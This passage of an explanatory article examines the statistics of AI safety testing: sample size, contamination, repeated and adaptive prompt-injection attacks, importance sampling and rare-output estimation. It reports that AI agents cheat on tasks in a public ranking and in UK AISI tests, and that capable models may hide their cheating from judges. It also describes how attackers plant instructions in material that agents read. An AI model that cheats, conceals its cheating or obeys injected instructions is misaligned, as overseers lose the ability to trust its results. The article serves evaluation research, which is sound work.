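The exam's average pass rate also hides large differences between prompts. The 18 models passed about 90% of all runs, but 15 of them failed the same variant in one family of spatial questions. That variant had 78 failures in 108 runs (72%), while the other three prompts in the family had 11 failures in total. Kelly and colleagues also score models on whether they pass all 16 runs across a family, and even GPT-6.2 Astra drops to 92.4% on this stricter measure. Roughly half of the models' shortfall on this measure came from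 prompts they failed every time, and half from prompts they failed only sometimes.

Academic researchers often use only part of a safety test set. According to Beyer and colleagues, the common sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers have cut them to as few as 40. Some do this to save computing time and others to focus on harder examples, and many document the choice poorly or not at all. The resulting sample is both small and selected. If attacks succeed on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 42% to 58%, and that range applies only to prompts like those on the list.

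### How hard sets lose their difficulty

Pass rates on a fixed set of difficult scenarios rise over time. Google's Gemini 3 had reached 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam by the time Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reported on the test. Part of such a rise can be real progress, and part can come from training on the questions, deliberately or not, once they are public.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe how two scores on the same test can measure different things without anyone cheating. A tester runs a fixed test on one version of a system and, a few months later, on the next. Between the two runs, the developers include the test questions in the training data without the tester knowing. The tester follows the same procedure both times, but the second score partly measures how well the system remembers the questions.

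Kelly and colleagues try to guard against this by publishing only 112 of their 544 prompts. If models start to do much better on the public prompts than on the private ones, training on the public ones is a likely reason. But if such training raised scores by only two or three percentage points, the effect would be hard to notice. A pass rate of 95% on 112 independent prompts has a random error of about four points either way, and the error will be larger here because the prompts come in families.

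Filtering and leakage both favour newer models, because the filter selects questions that older models got wrong and leakage helps models trained after the questions came out. A developer who compares a new model with its predecessor on an old hard set will therefore tend to overestimate the improvement. To measure the improvement fairly, the developer would have to run both models on new scenarios chosen without using either model's results.

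### Distance from real use

Even a fresh set with a perfect judge may have little in common with the inputs a system receives in practice. Kaur compared ordinary users' queries with two sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, and found little similarity on two measures. One was based on shared words, with more weight given to rare words, and the other used a neural network that places sentences with similar meanings close together.

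| Average similarity | Shared words | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Between prompts in the test sets | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between test prompts and real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

On other measures, which compare whole collections instead of pairs of prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real queries. This is a reason not to treat a good result on one as confirming a good result on the other.

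However, these numbers don't show that the sets are far from real attacks. If a share w of a system's traffic comes from attackers, the deployment distribution is a mixture:

P = (1 − w) × ordinary use + w × attacks

Kaur's real queries are a sample of ordinary use, so the comparison concerns only the first term. Designers of attack prompts want them to differ from ordinary use, and a set that differs in this way could still closely match the second term.

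Similarity of wording is also only a rough guide to whether the system fails about equally often on both kinds of prompt, which is what matters for a pass rate. Two requests that share almost no words can exploit the same weakness, and the system may refuse one request but answer another that differs by a single word. Kaur's result is a good reason to doubt that a pass rate on AdvBench applies to ordinary users, but it can't be used to calculate the size of the error.

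### Reading a ranking of agents that cheat

The security startup Gray Swan launched a public ranking of AI agents, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It reports how often each agent cheats on tasks in 25 scenarios. The lowest rate is 0.8% and the highest is 62.8%. If every scenario counts equally, an agent could get the highest rate by always cheating in about 16 scenarios and never in the rest, and the lowest by cheating a fifth of the time in just one.

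| Model | Cheating rate | Equivalent number of scenarios, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 15.7 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 different scenarios, and Grok 4.7 in at least 13, so a couple of odd scenarios can't explain the gap between them and the top three. The ranking is good evidence that these two models cheat much more than the others in situations like the ones Gray Swan chose.

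The order within the top three is less certain. Claude Fable 5.2 could have reached 4.1% by cheating every time in one scenario and almost never in the rest, or by cheating occasionally in many. The gap between Fable and Gemini 4 Neon is about as large as one scenario could produce. If Gray Swan had left out one scenario in which Neon always cheats and Fable never does, the two would be nearly tied. Running the same 25 scenarios thousands more times wouldn't settle the order, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of scenarios.

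Judge error can also distort how models rank. If one model hides its cheating better than another, the judge will catch a smaller share of that model's cheating and the model will rank higher than it should. This is a realistic possibility, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that more capable models could put more effort into concealing what they do.

To measure cheating, a tester needs scenarios that offer an opportunity to cheat, and Gray Swan chose which opportunities to include. Users would see less cheating than the tracker reports if their tasks offer fewer or less tempting shortcuts, and more if their tasks offer more. So the rates of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra don't measure how often either model cheats in ordinary work.

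The rates can't be combined with those from other tests of cheating either. AISI measured how often models took forbidden shortcuts in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model searches for a hidden piece of text within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, in 475 runs each, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated 12.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%. The drop from GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could be due to changes OpenAI made between the models or to differences between the two tests' scenarios. Running both models on the same scenarios, with the same judge, would show whether the newer model cheats less.

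## How repeated and adaptive attempts change the rate

The online shop's agent passed 85% of its hard conversations when the tester ran each one once. But a customer who wants an undeserved refund can keep trying, either by sending the same request again or by studying the agent's refusal and changing the request. A tester can often predict the effect of repetition from the results of single attempts. The effect of adapting the request is harder to predict because it depends on the skill of the person or program doing it.

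### Repeating an attempt

Suppose each attempt at a scenario makes the system fail with probability p, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one failure in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If a system withstands 99% of single attempts (p = 1%), the chance that it fails at least once is 9.6% over 10 attempts, 63% over 100 and 98% over 392.

The formula describes one scenario, whereas a published rate is usually an average over many. Say that a scenario "breaks" when at least one attempt at it succeeds. If every scenario in a set fails 1% of the time, 100 attempts at each will break about 63% of them. If 1% of the scenarios always fail and the rest never do, the failure rate for single attempts is also 1%, but 100 attempts at each will still break only 1%. For a set of N scenarios, the expected share that breaks is

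(1/N) Σ [1 − (1 − f(x))^K]

where f(x) is again each scenario's own probability of failure. For a given average, this share is largest when all scenarios are equally vulnerable and smallest when each one either always fails or never does. The difference can be large even for a few attempts. An agent that always fails the same 30 of the shop's 200 hard conversations will still have a failure rate of 15% after ten attempts at each, while an agent with a 15% chance of failing each conversation will have failed about 80% of them.

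Anthropic's July 2026 safety report for Claude Opus 5 contains a real example. The tests concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, hoping the agent will follow it. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario, and the model had no safeguards beyond its own training.

| Test | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios that broke | Expected if all were equally vulnerable |
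|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) | 67% |
| Operating a computer | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7%) | 66% |

The two tests have almost identical success rates per attempt, but the successes are spread very differently across scenarios. In the computer test, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where about one attempt in 13 succeeded. The other 13 scenarios each had no successes in 200 attempts. In the software test, about 45 successes were spread over 13 scenarios, so a persistent attacker had a fair chance of breaking any given scenario.

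Which column matters more depends on the threat model. Someone who wants to hijack a particular company's agent will keep trying, so the share of scenarios that break is the more useful figure. For attackers who don't care whom they hit, the average success rate is more useful. Anthropic noted in its safety report for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, that one malicious instruction on a public web page could affect any agent that reads the page. If agents read it 10,000 times and it works 0.5% of the time on average, the attacker can expect about 50 successes, whether the failures are concentrated in a few kinds of task or spread over many.

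### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Making 1,000 attempts at every scenario is expensive. Feng, Liu and colleagues propose a way to predict the result from fewer, called SABER, in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026). They assume that the failure probabilities f(x) follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average failure probability is α/(α + β). For large N, the share of scenarios still unbroken after N attempts is then approximately

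[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The part in square brackets doesn't depend on N, so α controls how quickly the unbroken share falls as N grows. If α is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts multiplies the unbroken share by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4. If all scenarios were equally vulnerable, the unbroken share would be (1 − p)^N, which falls much faster. The decline is slower with a Beta distribution because the easy scenarios break early, leaving mostly hard ones for later attempts.

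To estimate α, the tester makes n attempts at each scenario, counts the successes, and finds the values of α and β that make those counts most likely. This is the beta-binomial model again, the one that gives a bound for families of similar scenarios. The measured success rate after n attempts then serves as a starting point for the prediction:

success after N = 1 − (1 − success after n) × (n/N)^α

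If 60% of scenarios break within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, then 84% are predicted to break within 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.4 × 0.4).

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful prompts from HarmBench, using all 12 combinations of three automated attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per prompt, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. In the worst case, the method predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%.

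A simpler method, which treats each prompt's observed success rate as its true one, was wrong by 12.04 points on average. It predicts that a prompt with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. But a prompt with a true success rate of 1 in 300 has a 72% chance of no successes in the first 100 attempts and a 96% chance of at least one within 1,000.

The experiments also showed that a ranking based on single attempts can reverse. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts it led by 93% to 75%.

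SABER's predictions apply only to the combination of prompts, attack, model and judge that produced the data. Each extra attempt is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses at random, about 63% of scenarios will be recorded as broken within 100 attempts even if the system never failed. The Beta distribution also implies that every scenario will break eventually, which may be false. The method assumes that no attempt benefits from earlier ones, so it can't predict how often an attacker who learns from earlier attempts will succeed.

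### What three points on a curve can show

The startup Gray Swan has a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. It collected the attacks in a public competition and kept a subset that worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates against Opus 4.5 of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred.

If all scenarios were equally vulnerable and attempts were independent, a rate of 4.7% for one attempt would rise to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The actual rate is close to the first of these figures but far below the second, so some scenarios must be much harder to break than others, or different attempts must exploit some of the same weaknesses. The table compares the actual results with those for three invented sets of scenarios, assuming independent attempts.

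| Scenarios | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | – |
| All fail 4.7% of the time | 4.7% | 38.2% | 99.2% | 100% |
| 63% fail 7.5% of the time, the rest never | 4.7% | 34.1% | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| 57% fail 8.2% of the time, the rest 0.15% | 4.7% | 33.4% | 63.0% | 90.4% |

The last two rows both match the published figures to within half a percentage point. In one, the attacker's success rate never exceeds 63%, however many attempts they make, while in the other it reaches 90% after 1,000 attempts. Three averages can't distinguish between these cases. Success counts for each scenario would help more, but they would still leave some doubt about the scenarios where no attempt succeeded.

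A plateau could also come from a limited set of attacks. Gray Swan's benchmark reuses attacks that people wrote against other models, and a hundred of those may miss attacks that someone could write specifically against Opus 4.5. Anthropic expected that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses would do better than the benchmark suggests.

Later models have much lower attack success rates. *The model regressed. The harness shipped*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 4.8, gives rates after 100 attempts of 6.0% for Opus 4.7 and 9.6% for Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's tool-use benchmark. The drop from 63.0% may overstate the progress, because the older and newer figures may not cover the same attacks. Gray Swan scores the benchmark both with and without attacks that come directly from the user, and direct attacks succeed more often.

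Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on a newer benchmark of hidden instructions. The attack success rate was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. On the same benchmark, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 3.1% to 20.0%, so one attempt against Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 against Opus 5. If all scenarios had been equally vulnerable, Sol's rate with 15 attempts would have been about 38%.

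### Attempts that learn from earlier responses

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured what happens when an attacker can react. They wrote 21 scenarios in which an AI agent has a job, such as reviewing expense claims or drafting replies to support tickets, and an attacker controls part of what the agent reads. A program checks the agent's output for a specific violation. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, which gives nine pairings. Each pairing ran five battles per scenario, for a total of 945.

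A battle lasted up to 15 rounds and ended at the first success. The attacker could see its earlier attempts, the defender's responses and the checker's feedback. The defender started each round with no memory of the previous ones, as if the attacker had opened a new session.

| Defender | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
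| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The rates for 15 rounds reflect both repetition and learning. One way to separate them is to calculate the highest rate that repetition alone could produce. Across all three defenders, attacks succeeded in the first round in 3 of the 945 battles. If every scenario had that same chance of failing in each round, 15 independent rounds would break 4.7% of scenarios, and any variation between scenarios would lower that figure. The observed rate was 11.4%, which suggests that learning contributed, but three successes are too few to measure the first-round rate precisely.

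Jain and colleagues also ran a direct comparison on three of the scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 battles. Attackers without that history won none of 36, although they too had 15 attempts. Even allowing for the small sample, the success rate without history is unlikely to be above 10%, compared with 36% for attackers with history. Some of the benefit of history may come from avoiding repetition rather than from understanding the defender. An attacker with no record of its earlier attempts can't avoid repeating them, so its 15 attempts may have included only a few distinct ones.

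The defender's memory also affects the rate. In another comparison, attackers succeeded in 31 of 54 battles when the defender forgot each round and in 17 of 54 when it remembered. An agent is therefore easier to attack if its users can start a new conversation whenever they like than if it keeps a record of each user.

Success rates also depend on which model attacks. Against the same defenders, Opus won 17% of its battles as the attacker and GPT-5.4 won only 5%. Jain and colleagues note that attacking models sometimes refuse to attack, so a low success rate can partly reflect the attacker's restrictions. The success rates they measured were still rising at round 15, a limit they chose to save computing costs, so the range of 7.9% to 16.8% is not an upper limit.

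Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report much larger increases in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's restrictions). The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, drawing on three kinds of automated search and a competition with over 500 human participants. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

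Nasr and colleagues tested two of the defences, which change how the model's instructions are laid out, with stock and adaptive attacks on the same benchmark, so the results can be compared fairly closely. The benchmark's stock attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

However, the adaptive search used both a different method and far more computing power, so the rise can't be credited to learning alone. Separating the two effects would have required giving the stock attacks a similar budget or limiting the search to a few tries. Nasr and colleagues didn't need to do this because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it took. They kept each defence's original test where they could, and warn that the success rates aren't necessarily comparable between defences.

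Their results show that a defence can have a near-zero rate against a fixed list of attacks and still almost certainly fail against someone who studies it. They don't show how quickly the rate climbs as the attacker learns. Jain and colleagues' experiment is smaller and has weaker attackers, but it keeps the number of attempts equal, so it gives better evidence about how much learning itself raises the rate.

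Many tests fall between a fixed list of attacks and a fully adaptive attacker. Anthropic's software-writing test of Opus 5 used Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan that had practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models. That practice may not carry over well to a new model. Jain and colleagues found that successful attack sequences, when replayed, worked 67% of the time on the same model but only 12% of the time on a different one. An attacker that had practised on Opus 5 itself might have broken more than the 13 scenarios that Shade broke.

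Changes in the attacker also make it hard to compare models over time. Shade succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 10% of software scenarios within 200 attempts in Anthropic's earlier tests, compared with 33% for Opus 5 on a later version. The newer model may not be weaker, since Gray Swan designed Shade to keep improving. Opus 5 did better on the later version than its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.8, which failed in 23 of 40 scenarios.

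### Reporting success against effort

With enough attempts, nearly every system fails somewhere. Dziemian (2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 AI models, and every model failed at least once. If the attempts were independent and evenly divided, at about 21,000 per model, a model that failed on average only once in 7,000 attempts would have had a 95% chance of failing at least once. The fact that every model failed therefore doesn't separate strong models from weak ones.

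A curve of attack success against number of attempts is more informative than a single rate. It shows the share of scenarios in which an attack has succeeded after one attempt, ten, a hundred and so on, so readers can pick the point that matches the attacker they are worried about. Developers don't always publish one. In a comparison of four companies' safety documents from mid-2026, the technology news site VentureBeat found that only Anthropic gave prompt injection results at several numbers of attempts.

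Repeated attempts can raise the success rate much more in one use of a model than in another. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 produced no successes in a software-writing test. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With extra safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

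The far end of a curve is often imprecise because it depends on a small number of scenarios. When Anthropic added a safeguard to Claude Mythos 5 in the software test, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. The safeguard probably didn't make the model more vulnerable, because with so few successes, chance could easily change that number by two or three.

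The effort behind one attempt also varies between tests. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, an attempt is one message from a language model. Nasr and colleagues mention a widely used automated attack that queries the target model 512 times in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 times in total, to produce one short piece of text. Shade's 200 attempts don't include its practice on earlier models. A curve is easier to interpret if the tester also reports the number of queries, the computing cost and the hours of human work, including preparation.

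Testers can summarise an attacker's effort as the number of attempts needed to get a first failure. For a single scenario with a constant failure probability p, the average is 1/p attempts. If p is 1% and each attempt costs 10 cents, that is 100 attempts and $10. But the average is misleading for a varied set of scenarios, because a few nearly unbreakable ones can dominate it. In SABER's model, the average number of attempts to a first failure is infinite whenever α is 1 or less, and Feng and colleagues found that α was often below 1.

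Campaigns that end without a failure cause a similar problem. Suppose five testers attack the shop's agent. Four first make it fail after 10, 60, 140 and 300 attempts, and the fifth gives up after 500. The four successful campaigns average about 128 attempts, which makes the agent look easier to break than it was because the hardest campaign is left out. Nobody can calculate the true average, since the fifth tester might have needed 501 attempts or 50,000, but the median of all five campaigns is 140 either way.

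Feng and colleagues use a higher threshold and predict how many attempts per prompt it takes to break 95% of the prompts. From 200 attempts per prompt, they predicted 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These are useful approximations, but the last is not really a forecast, because they had already made more than 197 attempts per prompt.

Real attackers may not be able to make hundreds of attempts. Anthropic describes its tests as deliberately permissive, because attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are targeting and risk detection each time they try. Suppose each attempt on the shop's agent has a 1% chance of working, and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the customer banned. The chance of success before a ban is

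0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

Without the risk of a ban, the same customer would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The lower figure holds only if a banned customer can't open another account.

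## Estimating a deployment failure rate from scenarios chosen to fail

A test aimed at failures can still be used to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, if the tester knows how much more often each scenario appears in the test than in ordinary use. If the online shop's tester picks one kind of conversation a thousand times as often as it occurs with customers, each failure in it should count as a thousandth of a failure. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

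### Weighting each failure

The failure rate in use is Σ P(x) f(x), where P(x) is how often a scenario occurs in use and f(x) is its probability of failure. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x), how often the test selects the scenario, leaves the sum unchanged:

Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × f(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the test distribution, so a tester can estimate it by drawing scenarios from Q. Each failure counts as P(x)/Q(x), which is its weight, and each pass counts as zero:

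estimated failure rate in use = (sum of the weights of all failures) / n

Suppose the shop's agent fails in every conversation of one kind and never in any other, and this kind makes up 1 in 10,000 ordinary conversations. The tester draws from it half the time, choosing at random among real examples, so every failure has the same weight:

weight = 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002

About 50 of 100 draws fail, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 100, or 1 in 10,000. The number of failures has a standard deviation of 5, so the relative standard error is 10%. Direct sampling needs about 100 failures for the same precision, which takes about a million conversations.

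This example is unrealistically favorable because it assumes the tester already knows exactly where the agent fails, which would leave little need for a test. In a more realistic version, the tester only suspects that the shop's hard conversations are risky. As in the earlier example, hard conversations make up 1 in 2,000 of the total, and the agent fails 15% of them. The agent fails 1 in 10,000 conversations overall, and hard conversations account for 75% of those failures.

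The tester draws 500 hard conversations and 500 others. About 75 of the hard conversations fail, and because each failure has a weight of 0.001, together they give an estimate of 0.75 failures per 10,000 conversations. A failure in any other conversation has a weight of about 2, but there is a 98.8% chance that the 500 draws contain none. In the remaining 1.2% of tests, a single such failure adds 20 per 10,000 to the estimate. The average over many repetitions would be exactly right, but nearly every individual test would give an estimate about a quarter too low.

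### Two conditions

The tester has to know P(x)/Q(x) for every failure. If the hard conversations make up 1 in 500 deployment conversations rather than the assumed 1 in 2,000, their contribution to the failure rate is four times the estimate, and running a larger test won't reveal the mistake.

Every scenario that can fail in use must also have some chance of selection. If Q(x) is zero for some of them, the sum leaves their terms out:

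expected estimate = true rate − Σ P(x) f(x) over the scenarios the test can't select

The subtracted sum can't be negative, so an unsearched region can only bias the estimate downward. If the shop's tester draws only hard conversations, the estimate approaches 0.75 per 10,000 as the test grows, and the error bars shrink around that figure. Nothing in the results shows that a quarter of the failures are missing.

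### Cars and robots in simulation

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues gave an early demonstration of importance sampling for trained AI agents, using simulated humanoid robots and a simulated racing car. For the car, the starting condition was the shape of the track, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure.

They showed that finding a failure and estimating a failure rate call for different tests. The quickest way to find one is to run the single scenario most likely to fail again and again, which gives no information about any other scenario. For an estimate, the random error depends on

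Σ P(x)² f(x) / Q(x)

which is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x) × √f(x). The best test for estimating a rate therefore favours scenarios that are likely to fail, but also those that are common in use.

Nobody knows f(x) in advance, so Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict it from the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. Their program drew starting conditions from the usual distribution, kept each with a probability based on the network's prediction, and ran the compute-intensive simulation only for those it kept. Because they had set the rule for keeping conditions, the researchers knew every selection probability up to a common factor, which they could estimate with little computation. Poor predictions made the failure-rate estimate less precise but didn't bias it, provided that no failing scenario had a predicted risk of exactly zero.

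| Task | Episodes with random testing | Episodes with the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: find one collision | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Car: estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14-fold |
| Humanoid: find one fall | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |
| Humanoid: estimate the failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents, and the estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence. Choosing scenarios to fail helps much less with estimation than with finding a failure, because a search can stop at one failure, while an estimate has to cover every important kind of failure.

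Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates against 5 million ordinary episodes for the car and 20 million for the humanoid. Few developers could run that many episodes on a real system, and without them it is hard to notice if the predictor badly underestimates the risk from some starting conditions. If it does, a limited test will often underestimate the failure rate, as in the shop example. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running an ordinary random test and using its result if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

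The shop could copy this design. A program that needs little compute would score every recorded conversation for risk, then select the risky ones more often, using known probabilities and giving all the others a minimum chance of selection. Both conditions would hold for the recorded traffic, but not for kinds of conversation missing from the records.

### Human testers and open-ended language

Neither condition normally holds when people write the scenarios. Suppose a tester writes a message that makes the shop's agent fail. To weight that failure, she would need to know how likely she was to write that message, which depends on her habits, her mood and the agent's earlier replies. She would also need to know how likely a customer is to type it, but almost any long message is too rare, word for word, for anyone to measure its frequency.

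To estimate the deployment failure rate, an evaluator could group test messages into kinds, such as complaints about late deliveries, and weight each kind's failure rate by its share of real traffic. But testers write difficult examples on purpose, so their late-delivery complaints will probably fail more often than customers' do, which pushes the estimate up. The estimate also leaves out failures on kinds of message the evaluator didn't think of, which pushes it down. The two errors may partly cancel, but the test results don't show by how much.

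Coverage is just as hard to establish, because people look for failures where they expect them. For example, a team that writes scenarios only in English has no chance of selecting a failure that occurs only in Polish.

Instead of using weights, evaluators can learn from past models how failure rates on a hard set relate to failure rates in use. Williams and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's sets of real conversations that had caused trouble before. For each of nine kinds of disallowed content, they fitted a line to the results of earlier GPT-5 models and used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate in use. Replaying ordinary conversations gave a better prediction for six of the nine kinds.

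The hard sets did even worse at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. When a behaviour's rate in deployment changed by a factor of at least 1.5, comparing models on the hard sets predicted the right direction 54% of the time, while replaying ordinary conversations did so 92% of the time.

### Weighting a model's responses

Importance sampling works better on a language model's responses than on its users' messages. The model generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each one a probability, so anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate how likely the whole response is.

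Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used this to estimate f(x) for individual requests. They drew responses from a deliberately less safe version of a model and weighted each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered version. They could blend the original model into the altered version so that no possible response was left out. On 313 harmful requests to small open models, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 responses.

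Such an estimate applies to one wording of one request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective, and the probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Even a very precise f(x) is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate in deployment, which also depends on how often people use each wording.

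*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) used a related method to estimate how often a small model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. The method sampled from several versions of the model's output distribution, each tilted towards such text to a different degree, and combined the results.

### Rare outputs over random inputs

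The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has studied the harder problem of averaging over inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) made the problem manageable by using artificial inputs. They drew each token independently from a known distribution, so they could calculate each input's probability, P(x), exactly. An input counted as a "failure" if the model's top choice for the next token was a particular token.

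The study used three very small language models and eight input distributions. For each combination, it ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could make only about 65,000 model calls per target, so random sampling would almost always have missed the target token.

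Two of the methods used importance sampling, favouring inputs that raised the target token's score. Importance sampling assumes nothing about the shape of the tail (the rare, extreme part of a distribution). But as Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* points out, it can't give a positive estimate when inputs that produce the target are too hard to find.

Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that gives a particular output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

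A third method avoids the search. It records the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) for a sample of inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 records into more than 4 billion synthetic ones, and counts how many would produce the target token. The method assumes the two parts are independent even in the extreme cases that matter, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, for example if both tend to be extreme at the same time.

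Importance sampling did best overall in Wu and Hilton's comparison, but its estimates were often exactly zero, which their scoring rule couldn't handle. So before scoring, they adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester with a real system wouldn't know.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with a scoring rule that accepts estimates of zero. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method gave estimates that were too high. They also tested multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, if a tenth of the remaining cases pass each of nine successive thresholds, the final event has a probability of 1 in a billion.

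Their version of splitting moves through possible activations instead of text. It assumes that each activation, after rescaling, varies independently and follows a Student-t distribution, which makes extreme values more likely than a normal distribution does. The estimates were less biased than those from recombination but more scattered. When the scoring rule penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better on two of the three models and tied on the third. When it penalized underestimates much more, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a system is safe enough to release might reasonably prefer overestimates.

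All of this evidence comes from models with one to four layers. Some extreme activations in the calculation may also not correspond to any real text. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as a diagnostic, not a guarantee of safety.

ARC has since tried to avoid sampling altogether. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, approximate how activations are distributed at each layer of a simple neural network. Their method outperformed sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, and its advantage was larger for rarer events. But the networks had random, untrained weights and random numerical inputs, so the result doesn't yet apply to a chatbot.

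### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead samples queries from the deployment distribution, measures f(x) for each, and uses the highest values to predict the highest f(x) among many more queries. The sample need not contain any failures.

They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log f(x)), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it. On this line, −log f(x) shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose it halves:

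| Number of queries | −log f(x) for the riskiest query | f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |

A tester who ran 1,000 such queries once each would probably see no failures, but the line predicts that a deployment of 100,000 queries will include one that fails about one in every seven times it is run.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, with generated queries asking about 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer or keyword. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. It was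 too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low in 72% of cases.

Some forecasts were far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if 72% of forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

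The riskiest query's failure probability differs from the failure rate in deployment, so Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure across the whole deployment. That chance is 1 − Π(1 − f(x)), where f(x) is the probability that query x produces a failure and Π multiplies over all the queries. With samples of 1,000 queries, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

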